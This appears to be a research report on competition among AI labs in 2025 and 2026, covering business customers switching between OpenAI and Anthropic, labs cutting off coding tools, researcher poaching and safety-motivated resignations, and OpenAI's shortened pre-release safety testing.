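Ramp's card and invoice data record what businesses pay for, so they don't depend on executives' memories. Its index gives the share of businesses on Ramp that pay a given lab anything in a month, so a firm with one subscription counts as much as one with a bill of millions. The sample also leans heavily towards the United States, as The Decoder points out. Ramp has its own interests too, since it sells a switching service and shares many investors with Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026).

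Anthropic gained over six percentage points in March 2026 alone, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). It passed OpenAI in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). OpenAI then regained all the ground it had lost since the previous autumn, judging by the October figures in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), but Anthropic stayed ahead.

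| Month | Paying OpenAI | Paying Anthropic | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 40.6% | 16.6% | Freedom Bunker |
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% | Ramp |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | Axios |
| September 2026 | 40.6% | 43.8% | Ramp |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | Kharazian |

The rows come from different editions of Ramp's index, and the sample grew between them. VentureBeat reported a sample of more than 50,000 businesses in May, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reported more than 85,000 in October. Some of OpenAI's fall and recovery may therefore reflect changes in which companies Ramp counted.

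Much of Anthropic's rise came from companies that added Claude while keeping ChatGPT. In early 2026, 16% of businesses paid both labs, twice the share of a year earlier (Kharazian, 2026). By May, 52% of the businesses that used either lab used both (Ramp, 2026). Combined with April's figures, that is about 23% of all businesses in the sample. Kharazian suggested that companies may want different models for different teams, or may be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. The overlap kept growing after he wrote, which favours the first explanation, though a trial could easily last that long.

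By spring 2026 Claude had also passed ChatGPT as the most common choice of businesses buying AI for the first time, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026*. *The Great AI Switching* (jingwho), an independent dashboard built on Ramp's data, puts Anthropic's share of these buyers at 65%, up from 13% in March 2024. First-time buyers have no old prompts to rewrite and no habits to break, so a lab that falls behind can expect to lose them first. Ramp also found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had "switched" from another provider, but many businesses were paying both labs, so a good number of these customers had probably not left the old one.

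The shift among developers was sharper than the index suggests. In late 2025 and early 2026, almost everyone in the industry agreed that Anthropic was ahead where it mattered, and Claude Code was the "almost-undisputed leader" in coding agents, according to Second Thoughts. By May, many developers were moving back to OpenAI for coding. OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.5, was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and improvements to Codex had brought it closer to Claude Code. Anthropic was also suffering frequent outages, and its attempts to save computing power had accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times. Problems like these can give customers good reason to leave a lab even when its best model is not behind.

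Freedom Bunker reported that by September OpenAI was gaining business customers faster than Anthropic, and that spending on Anthropic's tokens through Ramp fell by 13% that month. Codex, the free use of it that OpenAI offered in the spring, and OpenAI's large price cut in July probably all contributed to the company's recovery, but Ramp's data don't separate their effects. The recovery took about five months from the low point in April, and OpenAI gave up some of its margin to achieve it.

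Even as prices fell, most of businesses' model spending still went to the top models. Claude Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5% of model spending on Ramp in October, slightly more than a month earlier. A lab without a model in that class would compete for the remaining 30%, where buyers care more about price. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, grew quickly, rising 2.2 percentage points in a month to 6.3%.

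### When the lab cuts off the customer

Coding tools that resell several labs' models make switching easier for developers. These tools depend on the labs for models, and the labs also depend on them for revenue. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and Freedom Bunker infers that they were Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which together had accounted for about $1.2 billion of a $5 billion run rate.

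In June 2025, Anthropic used its power as a supplier against Windsurf, an editor that competed with Cursor and whose users prized Claude for coding. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf had to turn to other companies that hosted Claude. The sale to OpenAI collapsed in July. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access after another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of the company.

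OpenAI made a similar threat after SpaceX, which also owns the maker of Grok, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. Cursor's change of ownership gave OpenAI the right to cancel. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and noted that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that his AI company had broken them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Musk's company had used OpenAI's output to train its own models.

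Cursor was better placed than Windsurf had been. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI served only 5% of Cursor's customers, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, Engadget reported. Cursor also had its own model, Composer, which it built by further training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, according to the investor Tunguz.

Developers who wanted OpenAI's models could have kept using them in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* explained that this would not have covered autocomplete or background agents. They could also have installed OpenAI's Codex extension in the editor, which would have kept them as OpenAI's customers and made Cursor less important to them.

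The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access when the deadline came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The editor, by then renamed Grok Build, got all the GPT-6 models, including Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing in September. Users who didn't pay OpenAI directly had therefore waited about three months for its best model.

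Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI said technical progress by the two companies' teams had made the agreement possible, and that the terms included stronger protections on the use of its models and their output. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI also wanted the revenue before its planned stock market listing, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* said that nothing confirms this.

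In both disputes, a lab acted because a rival had bought or was about to buy the tool, not because anyone's model had fallen behind. Such disputes give makers of coding tools a reason to support several labs' models, in case they lose access to one. Once a tool supports several, its users can also switch with a click when a lab falls behind.

### Fast losses or lasting ones

When lock-in is weak, a lab that falls behind loses business quickly but can win it back with its next good model. Strong lock-in means few customers leave at first, but it also makes it hard to win back those who do or to attract newcomers who started with a competitor.

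Ramp argues for weak lock-in, and OpenAI's recovery between April and September is the best evidence for it. The a16z survey and the OpenRouter study support strong lock-in, at least for customers whose systems already work. The two views are partly compatible, because companies can keep an account with a lab while giving it less of their work. Few businesses seem to close their accounts, but many open a second one with another lab, and can then easily move their next project to whichever model is better. In coding, where better models bring large gains and most of the money is, the evidence suggests that a lab that falls behind loses business quickly but can win most of it back.

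That conclusion rests on OpenAI, which was never far behind. GPT-5.5 came within months of Anthropic's clear lead, and even at OpenAI's lowest point, about a third of Ramp's businesses still paid for its products. Customers might stop testing a lab's new models if it stayed six months behind for a year. Second Thoughts judges that a lag of around eight months makes a product uncompetitive, but it bases this on Chinese labs, which also have less access to chips.

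A lab's view of lock-in should also affect how much it fears a delay. If it expects to regain customers with its next release, a few more weeks of testing mean a few weeks of lower sales. But a lab has a much stronger reason to release early if it believes that developers will commit to the first model that can do a new kind of work, because waiting could lose it those customers for years.

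## How Meta and Thinking Machines Lab lost and bought researchers

Researchers can leave a lagging lab almost as easily as customers can, and may cost far more to win back. Noam Shazeer helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, in 2021 and then quit, frustrated that Google was slow to turn it into a product. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal with his start-up, Character.ai, that also brought him back. He left again in June 2026 for OpenAI, according to *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind, some question if the lab can* (Kahn, 2026).

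### What ties a researcher to a lab

Frontier labs pay researchers partly in shares or options that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Usually nothing vests until the employee has stayed for a minimum period. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that this period is six months at Anthropic.

Suppose a lab grants a new researcher shares worth $4 million, a quarter of which vest each year. After one year, $3 million is still unvested. If the lab's valuation has doubled by then, the unvested shares are worth $6 million, and a rival has to offer at least that much to make up for them. If the valuation has halved, a rival can match them for $1.5 million. A lab's researchers therefore become cheaper to poach when it falls behind and its valuation drops. Options lose value faster than shares, because an option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and exercising it now gains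 the holder nothing if the share is worth less than that.

A lab can offset a fall in its share price with retention bonuses, which are cash payments to employees who stay until a certain date. It can also hold a tender offer, in which it arranges for employees to sell some of their shares, usually to outside investors. This lets the staff of a private company get cash without waiting for a stock market listing, and the prospect of another sale gives them a reason to stay. But employees who have sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to quit, and a lab that has fallen behind may have trouble finding investors who will buy at the old price.

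Computing power matters to researchers as well, because without enough of it they can't test their ideas. A lab that earns and raises less money will probably have less computing power to give them. Google is an exception because it makes its own chips, which Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent* describes as one of the most compelling recruiting tools in the industry. Yet Google may have lost Shazeer partly over computing power. Shortly before he announced his departure, the company moved capacity from his project to its London team, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Insider's *Из Google в Anthropic переходят еще два ключевых исследователя ИИ*.

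Researchers may also want to work on the strongest models. This motive is hard to separate from pay, because the labs with the strongest models tend to have the most promising shares.

### Meta's hiring after Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* called the release disappointing and, in at least one case, deceptive. According to a Wall Street Journal report it quotes, critics accused Meta of gaming a leaderboard to make a model look better than it was, and the company postponed a new flagship model.

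Meta had been losing researchers since well before then. Many of the people who built its early, well-regarded Llama models had gone to Mistral, a French lab that started in 2023. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left in late 2025 to start AMI Labs. He believes that human-level AI will not come from language models, so a better Llama 4 would probably not have kept him. Neither case fits the idea that a lab loses staff because its latest model is weak.

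Llama 4's reception changed how Meta hired. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally contacted hundreds of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs about joining a new "superintelligence" team of about 50 people, and offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new effort. It also recruited the investor Nat Friedman and hired Daniel Gross from Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Some of Meta's offers reportedly reached billions of dollars (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*).

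The amounts are uncertain because most come from unnamed sources or competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, accused Altman of exaggerating how common such offers were and said Altman was making counter-offers. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff soon afterwards that the company was "recalibrating" pay. Meta's effort to catch up therefore also raised costs for OpenAI, which was ahead of it.

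The best evidence that falling behind makes hiring harder comes from the candidates who hesitated or refused. Some were wary of Meta because of that year's troubles with its models and repeated reorganisations that had left it unclear who was in charge of what. Others found Zuckerberg's goal of superintelligence vague. Stratechery inferred from the "speed and desperation" of the recruiting that AI threatened Meta's main business more than outsiders had realised. A company that was ahead could presumably have hired some of the same people for less.

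Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4, and followed it with Muse Spark 1.3 in September. The money bought Meta a new team and a new line of models, but it is less clear that it made Meta one of the leading labs. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts for new AI labs, names Meta among the companies that "can't keep up" with OpenAI and Anthropic. But it says the same of Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in late October. Meta was also spending heavily on data centres at the time, so no one knows how it would have done without the new hires.

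### Meta's delay of Muse

Meta lagged its rivals after Llama 4, but on 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that it had delayed shipping Muse for several months "to focus on safety and security", without asking its rivals to do so first. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduced his post. His account suggests that falling behind does not always make a lab careless.

Zuckerberg argued that a lab has commercial reasons to be careful, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask and a lab faces liability if its models cause harm. He expected that trust and alignment (a model doing what its users and makers intend) would come to set products apart, and that any lab that neglected alignment would fall behind. On this view, a few months of extra safety work can improve a lab's competitive position.

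Zuckerberg's statement is direct but not strong evidence against the claim that a lab in Meta's position will release as early as it can. He was arguing that labs could set their own pace without an industry-wide slowdown, so it helped his case to say Meta had already done so. He didn't say when, or what Meta had tested or fixed. Meta's delay of its flagship model in 2025 had raised doubts about whether it could keep up, and an outsider can't easily tell a delay for safety from one the company needed anyway.

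Accounts also differ on what Meta delayed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse an advanced AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad* (2026) identifies it as Meta's personal AI agent. If Muse was the agent, Meta held back a product but kept releasing its Muse Spark models, so it gave up less than it would have by holding back a frontier model.

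Meta could also wait because, like Google, it earns its money from advertising. Better AI helps Meta choose which posts and ads to show people, but the company doesn't depend on selling access to a model.

### Why the founders left Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several colleagues from OpenAI. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, the largest first funding round Silicon Valley had seen. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta that October.

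On 14 January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab lost two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI, as Exame's *Executivos deixam startup de Mira Murati e retornam à OpenAI* (2026) reported. Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, went with them. Within a day there were reports that two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving, and that Guy was also going to OpenAI.

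Thinking Machines had no frontier model for these people to work on. By January its only product was Tinker, a tool that helps developers adapt open-weight models to particular tasks. The former OpenAI staff were used to frequent model launches, and some employees were frustrated by the company's unclear product plans, according to a former OpenAI researcher in touch with them. But the researcher also told Kahn and Goldman that the company had recently resolved those problems. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went to work under Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, rather than under its head of research, so they may have wanted to build products more than to train the strongest model.

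A wish to work on better models explains Tulloch's move less well. When he joined Meta, its latest model family was still Llama 4, and it was offering the largest sums of any company. The former researcher said the January departures also had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher is a single anonymous source, but Kahn and Goldman note that start-ups can rarely match the cash that the large labs pay. Start-ups' shares are also riskier. Google and Meta were offering researchers stock that vested quickly, sometimes within months, while OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about going public within a year or two.

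Pay doesn't fully explain the departures. Thinking Machines had been in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, about four times the July figure. If the co-founders expected the deal to go through, they had a reason to wait for it. Their departure suggests that they doubted it would, that OpenAI offered enough to compensate them, or that they wanted to leave anyway.

Murati told staff that the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to the publication Core Memory. But Simo said in a memo to OpenAI staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that she fired him on the Wednesday. Simo said OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. She also said the hiring had been in progress for several weeks, so OpenAI had been recruiting him before he was fired.

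Lilian Weng, another co-founder, returned to OpenAI in July 2026. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that she had been severely ill for months and wanted a more structured workplace than a start-up. Her departure therefore isn't evidence that the company's lag drove staff away.

Pay is probably the best single explanation for the moves to Meta and OpenAI, with the conflict between Murati and Zoph shaping how and when he left. The lack of a frontier model may still have mattered indirectly, because without a strong model or much revenue, Thinking Machines had little to show that its shares were as safe as OpenAI's.

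The former researcher suggested that Simo had also wanted to hurt the start-up's fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. This is speculation, but later in 2026 FutureSearch still put the total Thinking Machines had raised at just over $2 billion, so the $50 billion round probably hadn't closed. SSI did better after losing Gross. It raised $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia in July 2026 despite having released nothing, so losing a founder doesn't necessarily put investors off.

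Thinking Machines kept going, too. Murati previewed its "interaction models" in June (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). The company also reached a deal with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of computing systems from early 2027. Its general model, Inkling, entered the Artificial Analysis index in thirteenth place, and FutureSearch's median forecast for the company to have a frontier model is January 2032. If researchers mainly want to work at the lab with the best model, Thinking Machines should have trouble hiring for years.

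### Which labs keep their staff

The most widely quoted figures on staff turnover come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers through sources such as public LinkedIn profiles. Its talent report of May 2025 estimated how many employees were still at each lab two years after joining:

| Lab | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
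| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

These figures mostly cover people who joined in 2023 or earlier, so they don't measure how Llama 4's failure affected Meta. But they show that a lab can lose many people even when it has the leading model. OpenAI was at or near the top for most of that period, yet it retained staff only slightly better than Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse.

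The ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one. When more researchers left Google in June 2026, The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* gave the same figure, which probably came from the 2025 report rather than a new measurement. The ratio partly reflects the labs' sizes. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and each engineer was equally likely to cross over, the ratio would already be five to one. SignalFire has an interest in the subject because the start-ups it funds compete with the big labs for engineers.

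The departures from Google in 2026 are a better test of whether a lag drives researchers away. Kahn reported that by June DeepMind's models had lost their top places on the leaderboards and that it was releasing models more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. That month Shazeer went to OpenAI, and Anthropic hired John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on Gemini's coding tools and its training, were about to follow Jumper. These departures are consistent with a lag driving researchers away, because they came close together, after Google had slipped, and were to labs that were ahead.

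But the labs that were ahead were also about to go public, and could offer shares that might soon be worth far more. Jumper may also have left because science seemed to have become less of a priority at DeepMind after ChatGPT. In August a second group left, this time for a company with no frontier model. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, took Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals with him to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that plans to automate machine learning research, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026). Google invested in the start-up.

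Demis Hassabis, then running DeepMind, said that Google won its "fair share of the top talent" and had the broadest group of researchers of any lab. Semafor's reporter thought famous departures were often more embarrassing than harmful in practice, because recent graduates were more likely to make the next breakthroughs. The Straits Times took nearly the opposite view, that few engineers have extensive experience building very large models. Google's recovery supports Hassabis so far. The company launched Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon within five months of Shazeer's exit, though the people who left may have done much of the earlier work.

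A lab can also grow quickly without a strong model. Reflection AI, which builds open-weight models, went from about 60 employees in autumn 2025 to about 230 a year later, according to FutureSearch. Its first model, released on 16 October 2026, scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when a model needed 54 to rank fifth. Reflection had raised about $4.6 billion, so it had the money to hire, and many of its staff may have wanted to work on open models.

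### Resignations over safety

Some researchers leave because they think their lab is going too fast. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had also struggled to get enough computing power for his team. He then joined Anthropic, a rival he considered more careful.

Jacob Coxon made the same move in 2026 and then left Anthropic too. He worked on training new models and had chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. He announced on 8 September that he was quitting after four months. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly".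 He thought that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no financial interest in promoting the company. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised. Despite resigning, he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

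Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so he and Coxon evidently disagreed about whether leaving helps.

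Coxon was one of the first to leave Anthropic over safety, but others also did so in 2026. A safety researcher had left earlier in the year to write poetry, warning that the world was in peril. Joe Benton also announced his resignation and urged AI companies to let outsiders examine their models, according to ETV Bharat's Hindi report on Zuckerberg's statement (2026). OpenAI lost several people who had worked on safety or ethics, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led its mission alignment team. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists these departures without giving reasons, so they may be unrelated to the race.

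Public resignations probably understate how many people leave over safety. Until May 2024, OpenAI could take back a departing employee's vested shares if that person refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Even without such a rule, most people who hold shares in a lab have a financial reason not to damage it.

### When the need to keep staff favours caution

A lab that needs to keep worried researchers has a commercial reason to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, made this argument about OpenAI in August 2026, when the company paused some of its work on new models. He told Axios that even more of its researchers would leave without the pause. Freedman is an outsider and gave no figures, but OpenAI had just lost several senior safety staff. An open letter in favour of pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI's progress so that safety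 work can keep up, also had support at all the frontier labs.

Shazeer's first departure from Google is the clearest case of the opposite pressure. He was suspected of writing an anonymous memo that criticised the company as too bureaucratic, slow and averse to risk. A lab can lose people who want to see their work in use if it is too cautious, or people who fear the consequences if it hurries. Which group matters more to a lab depends on who would leave and how hard they are to replace. Safety staff alone may have little power to slow a release if managers think the company can launch its next model without them. Researchers who train the models, as Coxon did, have more power, at least if enough of them threaten to leave together.

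Researchers worried about safety also need somewhere better to go. When Anthropic looked clearly more careful than OpenAI, a worried OpenAI researcher could move there and keep a similar job and salary, so OpenAI had reason to fear losing people over safety. If researchers come to think, as Coxon did, that both companies are racing, they gain little by moving between them and may have to leave the industry to act on their concerns, which fewer will do. A lab that visibly takes more care than its rivals can therefore win staff from them, which gives those rivals a reason to be careful too.

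Unvested shares also discourage people from quitting over safety, especially when a stock market listing is near. After a listing, employees who can sell their vested shares have less to lose by leaving, so managers may have to take their objections more seriously. But resignations can also make a lab less cautious. When the most worried people leave, those who remain are on average more comfortable with the pace, and fewer will object to the next release.

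## OpenAI's release schedule and safety testing, 2024 to 2025

Days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, Jan Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Some of his colleagues thought the company had rushed the model's safety tests. Similar accounts of rushed testing appeared in April 2025, and that December OpenAI hurried to respond to Google's Gemini 3. Reporters have covered testing at OpenAI more closely than at other labs, so these episodes are the best cases for checking whether rivalry leads to less testing.

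### What testers do before a release

OpenAI tests new models for everyday harms, such as bad advice to someone in distress, and for the severe dangers listed in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model.

In much of the testing, testers give the model a fixed set of prompts, and another model often marks the answers. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such tests for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. They included known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Once the questions are written, a company with enough computing power can run these tests quickly.

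Other tests depend on people and preparation. Specialists may need weeks with a model to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon. Testers can also fine-tune a copy of the model (train it further), for example on material about viruses, to see how much it could help someone determined to misuse it. This requires specially prepared data and outside experts.

Some dangers appear late because a model's abilities depend on how people use it. A model that fails at a task may succeed with better instructions, extra tools or more time, so OpenAI calls its capability results a "lower bound". Testers discovered some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025).

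Other problems become apparent only after release. OpenAI modelled one of GPT-5.2's main tests on difficult real-world conversations that its existing models had not handled well. Testing those earlier models for longer before release might not have revealed the same failures.

### GPT-4o and the week of testing

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, citing three people, that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees.

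OpenAI did not dispute that its preparedness team had one week for the tests. A representative of the team said this was long enough to complete them but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem and in April had agreed on a fallback plan with senior managers, including Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, an internal board that reviews the results, that the board would have little time for its review.

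OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. She added that it had committed to allowing more time in future.

The fallback plan let OpenAI act on a bad result without missing its launch date, but it gave no protection against dangers that take longer than a week to find. The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, so they seem to have worried more about the precedent than about this model. The problem may have begun before GPT-4o. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

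There is strong evidence that the launch date compressed the tests, because an OpenAI representative confirmed it. The only evidence that a rival was responsible is the timing. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, but none of the people the Washington Post quoted said that OpenAI chose the date because of the conference or any competitor.

### From six months to days

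In April 2025, nine months after OpenAI's promise of more time for testing became public, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting only days, citing eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, while testers had just days for o3, a new reasoning model, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources also described less thorough tests and insufficient resources. One current tester called the approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

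Critics also objected to how OpenAI tested its models. The company had committed to checking whether someone could misuse its models to develop biological weapons, for example by fine-tuning them, but it had reportedly done so only with older, less capable ones. Its safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the company may then release a version that nobody has fully tested.

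OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required fine-tuning. It said automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to a new version of the Preparedness Framework, published days later. It let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It also removed persuasion and manipulation from the list of dangers to test for before release, which means less work for testers. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune he wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Another researcher found the change reasonable, because persuasion is hard to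 test for before release and OpenAI could deal with it through its terms of service.

Unlike the GPT-4o story, the April account includes a motive. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to speed up its releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. That is better evidence than timing alone, but the sources were unnamed, and people who test models may not know why managers chose a date. No document has confirmed the motive.

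The comparison with GPT-4 fits their explanation. OpenAI tested that model when no competitor was selling an equally good one, so it had relatively little to lose by waiting. But GPT-4's abilities were also harder to anticipate, and testers had fewer ready-made tests, so experience probably explains some of the faster testing of later models.

### Whether fewer days means less safety

OpenAI's argument about automation is convincing for tests that work like exams. If a specialist needs five minutes to mark each answer, 2,000 answers take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. A model can mark them all in an afternoon, and the results are just as good if it marks as accurately as the specialist.

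It is less convincing for open-ended searches. Suppose testers need 60 days on average to find a dangerous ability and are equally likely to find it on any given day. They would have a 95% chance of finding it in six months but only an 11% chance in a week. If automation made the search ten times as fast, they would have a 69% chance in a week. A week would match six months only if the search were about 26 times as fast.

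Automation might speed up the search that much when testers want to try thousands of variations on a known jailbreak. It would help much less with a study of how well novices do laboratory work with a model's advice, because the novices still need time to do it. Fine-tuning falls in between, since a computer can do the training but someone has to prepare the data.

When testers find a problem late, the lab also has little time to fix it. It may have to retrain the model, then check that the fix worked and caused no new problem. If the launch date is fixed, managers have to choose between releasing the model with the problem and falling back on an older version, as OpenAI had planned to do with GPT-4o.

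The right amount of testing also depends on how much the new model differs from the last one. A minor update may need only a few days, because most earlier test results still apply. Cutting testing from months to days is more worrying for a model with new abilities, such as o3. The published summaries of the Financial Times report include no example of a danger in o3 that longer tests would have caught. That is only mildly reassuring, because shorter tests are also less likely to reveal such a danger.

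### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, completing its recovery from a late start. On 1 December, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to Fortune, citing The Information. A source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) said the memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT.

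eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* reported that Altman put off advertising in ChatGPT, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse to free people for this. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also told teams to pause work on the video app Sora and on artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's long-term goal. The code red was to last eight weeks. OpenAI had declared earlier ones in response to Claude and DeepSeek.

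*Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) gives figures that help explain the alarm. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, while visits to Gemini's site rose 14% to 1.35 billion. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July. Most of the app's growth came before Gemini 3, and the November visits include more than two weeks before that model's release, so these figures don't measure how many users it took from OpenAI.

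Altman's fear was largely about future revenue. The Journal reported that he worried OpenAI might not earn enough to pay for the $1.4 trillion of deals it had signed if ChatGPT fell out of favour. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook the company in raw performance, it was "basically going to kill OpenAI's API business". But an OpenAI employee who worked on ChatGPT and coding did not expect developers to leave in large numbers.

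OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. On GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, against 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. If that comparison is fair, OpenAI's release lag was just over three weeks. OpenAI had declared an emergency when it was far less than six months behind.

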